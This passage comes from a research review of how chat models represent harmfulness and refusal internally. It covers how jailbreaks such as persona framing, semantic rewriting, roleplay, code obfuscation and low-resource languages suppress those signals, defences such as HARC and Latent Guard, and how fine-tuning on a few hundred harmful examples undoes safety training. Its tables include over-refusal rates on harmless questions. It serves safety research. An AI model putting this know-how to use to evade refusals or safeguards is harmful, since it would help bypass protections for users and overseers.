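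Semantic rewriting comes closest to lowering only perceived harmfulness. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-related text, which the model represents as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. But rewriting also changes what the prompt asks, so it is not equivalent to subtracting the harmfulness direction from an unchanged request.

The results are less clear for Qwen. Chua and colleagues first describe persona framing and semantic rewriting as scoring moderate to high on both signals in Qwen, but later write that rewriting drives the harmfulness signal below zero in both models. Because these descriptions conflict, the result for rewriting is more certain in Llama. Code-obfuscated prompts overlap with harmless ones in both models.

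### Signals during the reply

The activations before the reply cannot show what the model represents once it starts writing. Chua and colleagues therefore computed two more directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply:

$$v^{\text{reply}}_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}} \qquad\qquad v^{\text{reply}}_{\text{ref}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

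Here $\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average over harmful answers, which were obtained by ablating the refusal direction because the model would otherwise have refused. The other two averages come from answers to harmless prompts and from refusals. The reply harmfulness direction therefore compares harmful answers with answers to harmless prompts, and the reply refusal direction compares refusals with answers.

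During the reply, persona framing and semantic rewriting produced strong harmfulness and refusal signals, close to those for ordinary harmful prompts. Code obfuscation produced a moderate harmfulness signal, even though its prompts had looked harmless. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while generating it, but too late to change the course of the reply.

"Recognizes" may be too strong a word, because harmful answers contain different words from harmless ones, and the reply harmfulness direction may partly track the topic of the text the model has just written. Running a version of the reply inversion test partway through an answer could show whether strengthening this direction changes the model's judgment of its own text. For the map of attacks, Chua and colleagues measured each kind of prompt at the reply token where its signal peaked. This allows for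 attacks that reveal harm at different points, but it makes the signals look stronger than an average over the reply would.

The reply directions separate well in some models and poorly in others. At layer 27, their cosine similarity was 0.27 in Llama but 0.69 in Qwen, where they seem to point mostly the same way. Chua and colleagues report separable reply directions in all five model families they examined, but the separation before the reply varied more and was weakest in Mistral and Qwen.

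### Training the signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used these findings to design HARC, a training method intended to make either signal lead to refusal. It trains small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and leaves the original weights fixed. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the corresponding value for refusal at the last post-instruction token. The loss for a harmful prompt is

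$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. A prompt with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$ has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the loss reaches zero only when both values are at least 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalizes any positive value:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

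HARC applies the same losses to the reply directions. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and penalizes changes to the model's predictions on harmless ones.

The loss penalizes each signal separately, so the two become linked only because the model has to raise both on harmful prompts and lower both on harmless ones. Training brought the two directions closer together in the chosen layers (25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen). Prompts using persona framing or semantic rewriting moved towards the region of plainly harmful prompts, but code-obfuscated prompts stayed with the harmless ones.

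This exception may have arisen because the training data contained none of the code-obfuscation test prompts. The adapters may have learned to amplify activations that already looked somewhat harmful, which these prompts don't produce. Chua and colleagues instead attribute the exception to a weak training signal, since activations for these prompts are nearly at right angles to both directions. That explanation is less likely because it doesn't follow from the loss. A cosine's slope with respect to the angle $\theta$ is $-\sin\theta$, so it changes fastest at right angles, where each penalty is still about 0.5.

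Chua and colleagues compared HARC with the original model and five other safety methods. Circuit Breakers and RepBend retrain how a model represents harmful inputs, while CAST adds a refusal vector at run time under certain conditions. The attack score below is the average over semantic rewriting, persuasion, fictional framing and code obfuscation. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

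| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attack score | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack score | Qwen 2.5 7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Training on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
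| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC lowered the average attack score by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Other methods sometimes scored lower, but did so by refusing many more harmless questions. RepBend refused every XSTest question in Qwen, so its low attack score there is little evidence that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

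The attack score, which Chua and colleagues call an attack success rate, is the average of a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers fully complied, or that every answer was rated 2, which the judge's instructions reserve for warnings and general information. The factors of 4.67 and 4.75 therefore describe a drop in average harmfulness, and the number of successful attacks may have fallen by more or less.

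The averages also obscure HARC's weakest result, which was against code obfuscation. Its score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, while the scores for every other attack fell to 0.140 or below. The map included persona framing, the clearest case of high harmfulness with low refusal, but this evaluation did not.

HARC also reduced average attack scores in two larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen 2.5 72B. In these models, however, it increased over-refusal. On CoCoNot, another set of prompts used to measure over-refusal, the rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

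Much of the improvement came from parts of HARC that don't involve the two directions. Chua and colleagues trained a version with only the refusal examples and the penalty for changing harmless predictions, and tested it on three of the attacks. This version lowered the average score from 0.492 to 0.233 in Llama, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. In Qwen, the scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. So raising the two signals together accounts for about 30% of the total drop in Llama and 50% in Qwen.

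Against semantic rewriting in Llama, training on refusals alone lowered the score from 0.470 to 0.047, slightly better than HARC's 0.060. A model can evidently learn to resist this attack without training on its harmfulness signal, although here it also refused many more harmless questions.

HARC is meant to stop attackers who can only write prompts, so Chua and colleagues did not test whether it resists steering by someone with access to the model's weights. They did test further training on harmful examples, and about 160 examples were enough to undo HARC's protection in Llama. They did not test attacks designed specifically to defeat HARC.

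### When the refusal signal is active but the model complies

Chua and colleagues list as a main finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. Their map contradicts this for semantic rewriting, where the refusal signal was active and the model still complied. The map is consistent with the abstract's weaker claim that attacks suppress one direction or the other.

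Comparing the map with Zhao and colleagues' results suggests that the two signals don't determine whether a model refuses. In the map, the model usually refuses only plainly harmful prompts, which are also the only ones with both signals high. Zhao and colleagues' over-refused questions had low harmfulness scores and high refusal signals, yet their model refused them, so refusal doesn't always require both signals to be high. The map's rewritten requests had similar scores but usually weren't refused. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and measured the signals differently.

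The refusal direction may also measure something other than refusal, because Chua and colleagues did not select the prompts used to find it by whether the model had refused them. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so the direction could partly capture differences in phrasing or format. A rewritten request might share the phrasing or format of ordinary harmful prompts without making the model more likely to refuse.

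The layer may also matter, because layer 27 is close to the end of Llama's 32 layers and the signal there could be left over from an earlier stage of processing. The map also shows averages, which can be high even when the refusal signal is weak on many individual prompts.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond the final token. It studies activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those recorded in another, in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Patching only a narrow span of tokens restored refusal more often just after the harmful concept appeared, where refusal first formed, than at the final token, with peak refusal rates above 60% and near 30% respectively. With a span of six tokens, the final token did slightly better in Qwen. If part of the refusal decision forms in the middle of the prompt, measuring only at the end could miss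 what an attack changed.

### Whether a suppressed signal causes compliance

All these maps show which signals are low when an attack succeeds. An attack might make the model comply by lowering the refusal signal, or it might change something earlier that causes both the compliance and the lower signal. To tell these apart, a researcher has to restore the signal while keeping the jailbreak prompt unchanged.

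Chowdhury, Chang and Li ran experiments of this kind on four models in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026). They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both inside the same roleplay text. Averaged over four roleplay texts, refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and benchmark.

To measure what the roleplay changed inside the model, they took the difference in means between the harmful and harmless requests with and without the roleplay. If $r$ is the difference without it and $\delta$ the difference with it, their score is

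$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along the original direction as before, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. For example, if $r$ is (10, 0) and $\delta$ is (2, 3), the score is 0.2.

| Where the contrast was measured | Roleplay removed refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not given here |
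| Template tokens before the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The scores come from late layers in three of the models, on AdvBench requests. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but mostly disappeared just before the reply, and it weakened more when the roleplay succeeded. This agrees with Chua and colleagues' result for persona framing. In most of the models, adding the roleplay also removed a short system message, which could have contributed to the change. Gemma's scores followed the same pattern, though its prompts had no system message in either condition.

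Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing contrast back to the template tokens without changing the roleplay prompt. At the best settings, the model refused every harmful request that had succeeded with the roleplay prompt. They had computed the added vectors from the same requests, so this result alone doesn't show that the method works on new ones.

Related edits did work on new requests, but they also made the models refuse more harmless ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations towards the average measured without the roleplay's scenario text, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. As in the prefill experiments, the restored refusals may reflect only a general push towards refusing, so they don't prove that losing the signal made the jailbreak work.

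In Llama, replacing the outputs of three attention heads with their values from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. The reverse edit, which put the outputs from the scenario prompt into the prompt without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. These heads affect the response, but they reproduce only part of the scenario's effect. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore claim that these parts of the model have a causal influence, not that the weaker contrast before the reply explains the jailbreak.

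The features that change most during an attack may not be the ones that make it work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested this on four successful attacks, setting to zero the three features in each whose activity had increased most compared with the original request. The model still didn't refuse any of them. The researchers suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features, so the rest compensate for the loss of a few.

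In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead chose features by their estimated effect on the output. They compared each jailbreak prompt with the original request the model had refused, then copied feature values from the original into the jailbreak one token at a time, updating their estimates after each change. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average to restore the first token of the original refusal. This is a weaker test than reading the whole reply, because a reply can begin like a refusal and still help with the request.

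Kumar and Ahuja argue that a single explanation, such as lower harmfulness or lower refusal, may not cover every jailbreak. In one attack that told Llama it was running in a special developer mode, two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. At a template token, one change strengthened a feature that is active on harmful requests. The other weakened a feature that is active on harmless questions about writing code. The prompt seems to have worked partly by making a harmful request look like an ordinary programming task, which measuring only harmfulness and refusal would not show.

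## What safety training changes between recognising harm and refusing

A jailbreak prompt does not change a model's weights, which come from two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further on instructions, answers and human preferences. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse. If harmfulness and refusal are separate inside a chat model, safety training could have changed either one, or only the connection between them.

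### Three hypotheses and their predictions

A base model's training text covers crimes, poisons and scams, and people's reactions to them, so the model probably represents some kinds of harm before any safety training. The connection hypothesis is that safety training mainly links this existing knowledge to refusal. The construction hypothesis is that it also builds a general representation of harmfulness out of narrower ones, such as those for explosives or fraud. The multiple-routes hypothesis is that it shapes several partly independent paths to refusal, perhaps one for dangerous instructions and another for abuse.

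| Hypothesis | Prediction for steering | Prediction for fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A harmfulness direction computed in the base model should cause refusals when added to the chat model | Refusal should disappear while the harmfulness signal stays |
| Construction | A direction that covers every category of harm should be much weaker in the base model than in the chat model | Refusal should disappear, with or without the general harmfulness signal |
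| Multiple routes | Ablating one direction should leave some kinds of refusal in place | Training on one kind of harmful request should leave other refusals mostly in place |

More than one of these could be true of the same model, and behaviour alone can't always distinguish them. Let $s_k$ be the strength of the model's feature for harm category $k$. Suppose one model combines these features into a general signal $G$ and refuses when $wG$ is large enough, where $w$ is the weight it gives that signal:

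$$wG = w\sum_k c_k s_k = \sum_k (w c_k)\, s_k$$

The right-hand side also describes a model that has a separate route of weight $w c_k$ for each category instead of the general signal $G$. The two models refuse exactly the same requests, but an intervention can distinguish them, because setting $G$ to zero would stop every refusal in the model that has it.

### Undoing refusal with a few hundred examples

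Zhao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions changes its harmfulness signal. To get harmful replies to train on, they subtracted the refusal direction while the model responded to harmful instructions. They then fine-tuned the model on 50 to 400 of these instruction–reply pairs, computing the loss only on the replies. The fine-tuned model accepted harmful instructions outside its training data. Its harmfulness score on those instructions, measured at the last instruction token, hardly changed, even as the number of training examples grew.

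The connection hypothesis predicts this, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may mainly affect the style of the response. However, they found that a working refusal direction remains after fine-tuning. At the last post-instruction token, they calculated the difference in mean activations between harmful instructions that the fine-tuned model now accepted and harmless instructions that it accepted. Adding this difference to the activations for other harmless instructions still produced high refusal rates, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

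That result complicates the interpretation in two ways. The model accepts both groups of instructions, so they differ in harm but not in acceptance, yet the direction computed from their contrast causes refusal. The final token therefore seems to retain some information about harm even when the model is about to comply. The result also weakens any argument that a signal must have existed before safety training because it survives fine-tuning. The same argument would imply that the refusal direction existed before safety training, which few people would accept on this evidence.

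Undoing training doesn't reveal what the training did. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses when its harm signal, multiplied by the weight it gives that signal, exceeds 1.

| Stage | Harm signal | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, if it already represents general harm | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model, if it barely represents general harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat model after safety training, in either case | 3 | 1 | 3 |
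| Chat model after fine-tuning on harmful answers | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In one history, safety training changed only the weight, while in the other it raised the signal sixfold. The last two rows are the same in both histories, and a researcher can observe only those rows with a fine-tuning attack.

Fine-tuning also puts little pressure on the model to remove the harm signal. The loss falls when the model gives the harmful answer, and it does not penalize the model for representing the request as harmful. That representation might even help the model predict what a harmful answer contains. Reducing the signal's influence on refusal is enough, and probably easier, since Orgad and colleagues' pruning results suggest that recognizing harm and refusing rely on largely different weights.

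Other researchers have found that models fine-tuned to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes become unsafe in others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could happen because fine-tuning acts on a refusal representation that the areas share. If so, the routes to refusal in the multiple-routes hypothesis must overlap considerably. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the selective loss of refusals in Gemma is evidence against it.

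### What base models already do

To fill in the missing rows, a researcher has to examine a model before safety training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, an online post, reports that base models refuse harmful instructions more often than harmless ones. One reader found this unsurprising, arguing that a prompt that introduces a polite, helpful assistant leads the model to predict what such an assistant would write, and assistants often refuse harmful instructions. A reply added that the same model would probably predict less scrupulous responses if the prompt introduced a "henchman" instead.

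The result suggests that safety training strengthens a connection that already exists in weak form. But another reader pointed out that the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 did not learn from unfiltered web text. The pretraining data for the later Qwen2 includes instruction data and text that Qwen 1.5 generated. A base model of this kind may have learned refusals from an earlier chat model, in which case it does not reliably show how a model behaves before safety training.

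Similarly, Yeo and colleagues' sparse autoencoders could rebuild most of the Gemma chat model's refusal direction using features learned from the base model. Much of what makes up that direction may therefore exist before chat training, though this doesn't show whether the base model uses those features to refuse.

Researchers at Anthropic found evidence for the construction hypothesis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that, during fine-tuning, the model combines features for specific harmful requests, learned in pretraining, into a general "harmful requests" feature. This general feature would then respond when a user asks for help with any of those harms.

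The researchers examined a finished model, so they could only infer when each feature formed. They also suggest that the refusal directions in earlier work may represent general harm more than refusal. They add that Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ from the models in those studies because it had stronger safety training, which would require intervening further upstream. If so, the relative importance of connection and construction could depend on how much safety training a model received.

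The paper leaves open whether many features for specific harms feed one general signal and then a single decision, or whether different reasons for refusing stay partly separate throughout. The multiple-routes hypothesis concerns the second possibility.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* also describes specific content influencing a shared refusal signal. It proposes that the model computes whether to refuse in its early and middle layers, then writes the result into the residual stream. For a prompt about hugging, a feature for sexual content had the most influence on refusal. A specific feature can evidently drive the refusal signal, but this doesn't show whether a general harmfulness feature comes between them, or whether safety training created the link.

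### Recognizing harm without refusing in other languages

Safety training is likely to cover some languages much better than others. If this training mainly connects a model's knowledge of harm to refusal, the model might recognize harm in a poorly covered language and still fail to refuse. Aziz and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 23 languages and three chat models. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. The six low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer, each make up less than 0.1%. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

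| Harmful prompts refused | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| Low-resource languages | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% |

The seven languages in between averaged 78.9%. In the low-resource languages, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts on average, so they had not simply become erratic about refusing. Results in a single language could be much worse than the average. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones.

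Aziz and colleagues then measured how well their direction from the high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts in other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages.

A signal can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well and still be too weak to cause refusal. Suppose harmful English prompts score around 10, harmless ones around 2, and the model refuses above 6. If harmful prompts in Khmer score around 5 and harmless ones around 1, the signal still separates them almost perfectly, but the model answers both.

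The paper's title, which calls these "action failures, not representation failures", draws the distinction a little too sharply, because a lower score is itself a change in the representation. The direction also comes from the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal, so the signal that remains in Khmer could be a judgment of harm or a refusal signal too weak to take effect. Measuring the score at the last instruction token as well would help. If that score stayed high while the final-token score fell, the weak point would lie between recognizing harm and refusing. If both fell, the model would also be recognizing less harm.

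Adding the direction restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly in lower-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues made the intervention conditional on a small classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless based on the activations. They add the direction for prompts labelled harmful and ablate it for the rest. The table shows the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

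| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
| Classifier trained on high-resource languages | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 |
| With 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts added from the target language | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma refused more selectively in these languages without any change to their weights, so they must already have contained most of what they needed to do so. Llama got worse unless the classifier had been trained on examples in the target language.

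The models differ in why some harmful prompts still got past refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 93.7% of these prompts as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of them, and the model did not refuse even after the method added the direction. Aziz and colleagues had set the strength of the added direction from the scores of high-resource prompts, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation for Qwen. Some of the later processing that turns the signal into a refusal also seems to work less well in these languages.

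These results support the connection hypothesis as an explanation of why refusal fails to carry over between languages. They are weaker evidence about how that failure arose, because Aziz and colleagues did not examine base models or the languages in the safety training data. Their judge also labelled only whether the model refused, not whether its answer was useful, and a model that writes Yoruba badly may answer a harmful prompt without giving any real help.

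### Reading harm at the template tokens

A chat model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, so information about the request has to reach that token. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that safety decisions depend too heavily on information the model gathers in the template region, and that this makes even simple jailbreaks effective. The hypothesis fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refuse less often without the post-instruction tokens. It also fits the roleplay study, where the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly disappeared at the template tokens.

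The chat template also helps show what later training added. Ordinary web text contains few chat templates, so a base model has had little chance to learn what to do at template tokens. If refusal depends on processing that happens only at those tokens, later training probably created that processing. The harmfulness signal at the last instruction token could have come from pretraining, since ordinary text can also describe dangerous things.

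Safety training could make a model's refusals depend on the template without any developer intending it. Every refusal in the training data follows the same few tokens, so a model can lower its loss by learning to check for harm there. It doesn't have to learn to refuse when the template is missing or when it is partway through an answer. An attack that disturbs the information the model collects at the template tokens would then prevent refusal, even if the model still represents the request as harmful a few tokens earlier.

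### How a refusal vector reaches the reply

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced what happens to a refusal vector after it enters the residual stream. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, then estimated how much each connection between each model's parts contributed to the change in the reply. About 8% to 11% of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

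They also compared three ways of obtaining a refusal vector in the two smaller models: difference in means and two training methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through largely the same connections, and a set of connections found with one vector also worked for the others. Different directions can therefore act through shared connections, which is evidence against fully separate routes to refusal. However, all the vectors were applied at the same layer and for the same purpose, so the experiment was unlikely to find a route that starts elsewhere.

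An attention head's attention scores determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its values determine what information it takes from them. Cheng and colleagues steered the models away from refusal on 100 harmful prompts while blocking the steering vector's influence on one component at a time. The table gives the share of replies that were not refusals.

| Influence blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
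|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| On attention scores | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| On attention values | 6% | 25% | 33% |
| Directly on the MLPs | 57% | 9% | 50% |

Freezing the attention scores weakened steering the least, by an average of 8.83 percentage points across these prompts and a set of harmless ones, compared with 64 points for freezing the values.

Part of this result follows from how steering works. If $a_i$ is the score a head gives token $i$ and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into the head's output, adding the same vector $s$ to every token gives

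$$\sum_i a_i W(h_i + s) = \sum_i a_i W h_i + W s$$

because the scores sum to 1. (This leaves out a rescaling step before each head.) The steering term $Ws$ is the same wherever the head attends. In an ordinary refusal, the evidence of harm is in particular words of the request, and attention has to carry it from there to the template. Attention scores could matter a great deal for that and still hardly matter for steering.

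Other evidence suggests that refusal can affect attention scores. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When a harmful intention preceded a multiple-choice question, this feature interfered with the scores of attention heads that normally find the correct option, and they often attended to a wrong one. This task differs from refusing an open request, so the finding doesn't contradict the steering result, but it shows that a refusal feature may act by changing where a model attends.

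Cheng and colleagues also found that the steering vector, acting through individual attention heads, promotes words related to both refusal, such as "never" and "forbidding", and harm, such as "malignant". They take this as support for earlier claims that the two concepts are intertwined in refusal steering. But their vectors all came from contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts, so they were likely to mix the two concepts somewhat, however the model represents them internally.

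### Losing refusal in the late layers

A model can lose its refusal after it has processed most of the evidence of harm. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* steers two models towards a compliant persona, using a direction derived from prompts that tell the model to be compliant and prompts that tell it the opposite. The researchers tested this steering on 313 harmful requests and sorted the replies into refusals, bypasses (replies that complied) and degenerate output, which includes incoherent text. They added the persona vector at layer 20, and in some conditions then removed the persona direction from the activations. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

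| Intervention | Refusal | Bypass | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

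The intervention that produced the recovery to 96.8% removes the vector at the same layer where it enters, before any later layer can respond to it, so refusal was almost certain to return. The researchers treat this recovery as their strongest evidence that the persona controls refusal in the late layers, but the recoveries at layers 22 and 24 are more informative. They suggest that much of the persona's effect happens after layer 22, and that by layer 24 removing the vector can no longer recover about half of the lost refusals.

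The late location is also partly a result of the experiment's design, because a vector added at layer 20 can act only on the layers above it. This makes the experiment good evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing. While the model processes the prompt, layers 1 to 19 work exactly as they would without steering, so any judgment of harm they contain is unchanged, yet refusal almost disappears.

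More than half of the steered replies were degenerate, which suggests the steering was very strong. The benchmark has no condition that adds a random vector of the same strength, so general disruption may account for some of the lost refusals. The effect was smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Restoring the refusal direction helped when the researchers added it in later layers. Adding it at layers 22 and 24 together brought Llama's refusals back to 65.5%. Adding it at layer 14 restored almost no refusals, and 95.8% of the replies counted as bypasses. Those replies contained practically no harmful information according to the study's leakage score, so the early addition may have damaged the text rather than left the model free to comply. The researchers also say that early addition may introduce a separate kind of failure.

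Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, also point to the late layers, and they include base models. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that differ in a few words, such as making a bomb and making a book. They then copied activations from the harmless prompt into the harmful one and measured how far the prediction for the next token moved towards the harmless prompt's:

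$$\text{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert - \lVert P^{*}_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}\rVert$$

Here $P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the prediction after the copying, and a positive value means this prediction moved closer to the harmless one. The MLPs in late layers had the largest positive effects. In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect was about 0.01 in the base model and 0.05 in the chat model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was about 0.15 in both.

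The base models also show this late processing, so safety training probably didn't create it. The effect may not concern safety at all, because even a model that never refuses should predict different next words after a prompt about a bomb than after one about a book. The increase in Llama could come from learning to follow instructions as easily as from safety training.

The results for whole layers are hard to reconcile with the method. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing every activation in a layer with its counterpart from the harmless prompt. Everything after that layer would then run exactly as it does for the harmless prompt, and the effect would be equally large at every layer. They report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last one, so the replacement must have been incomplete or misaligned.

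They also propose that late layers produce a refusal signal and that the last layer determines whether the model acts on it. This rests on the bomb and book pair alone. Copying activations at layer 22 changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", and neither looks like the start of a refusal or an answer. The late-layer account therefore depends mainly on the persona experiment. That experiment and the steering study both support a narrower claim, that an intervention in the middle of the network or later can change refusal without changing how earlier layers process the request.

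### Whether safety training is shallow

Researchers often call safety training shallow, but the evidence for that depends on what they mean by "shallow". Safety training is easy to undo, since a few hundred examples were enough in Zhao and colleagues' test. But how easily it can be undone is a poor measure of how much the training changed the model. HARC trains the harmfulness signal directly, and a small set of harmful examples still undid its protection in Llama.

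The claim that refusal depends on a few token positions has moderate support. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* offers a plausible explanation, and several experiments find that refusal weakens at the template tokens while the request still looks harmful. But the activation-patching results suggest that refusal can begin to form in the middle of the prompt, so it probably doesn't depend on the template alone.

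The connection hypothesis explains the language results well, but it is probably incomplete as an account of training. In its strongest version, safety training teaches a model nothing new about harm. Zhao and colleagues connect their result to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly shapes the format of their responses. They leave open whether safety training also deepens a model's understanding of harm. Anthropic's evidence suggests that safety training adds at least a general category of harmful requests, even if knowledge of particular dangers was already there.

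Zhao and colleagues propose following the harmfulness representation through training. At each saved stage from base model to chat model, a researcher could measure how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, how similar its harmfulness directions are across categories, and how many refusals a fixed push along the general harmfulness direction produces. If only the number of refusals rises, training is mostly connecting the recognition of harm to refusal. If the category directions also grow more alike, training is building a general idea of harm too.

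## Defences that read the harmfulness signal, and their limits

A model often still represents a request as harmful after a jailbreak or further training has stopped it from refusing. A developer could therefore read the harmfulness signal and block any request that scores too high, whatever the model was about to reply. This works only if the signal stays reliable on unfamiliar text and an attacker can't change it.

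### How Latent Guard works

Zhao and colleagues built a detector of this kind, called Latent Guard. They run the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and, at every layer, average each group's activations at the last instruction token. For a new request, they compute the same harmfulness score that they used to study jailbreaks, averaged over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^{l},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}})\Big]$$

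The guard flags the request if $\Delta$ is above zero. Suppose a model has three layers, and a request has cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 with the harmful averages and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 with the harmless ones. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. Their mean, $\Delta$, is 0.1, so the guard flags the request, although it would not have done so using the last layer alone.

Latent Guard doesn't require a second model. The chat model already computes these activations while it processes the request, so the guard can classify the request before the reply begins.

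Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to label inputs as safe or unsafe. They tested both on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly: successful jailbreak prompts, harmless XSTest questions it had refused, and harmful SORRY-Bench requests it had answered. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's.

| Test cases | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
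|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Persuasion attacks | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Template attacks | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and its advantage was most consistent on persuasion. Its worst result relative to Llama Guard was on template attacks in Qwen2. Latent Guard flags only prompts with a positive harmfulness score, so its figures for jailbreaks match the shares of positive-scoring prompts given earlier.

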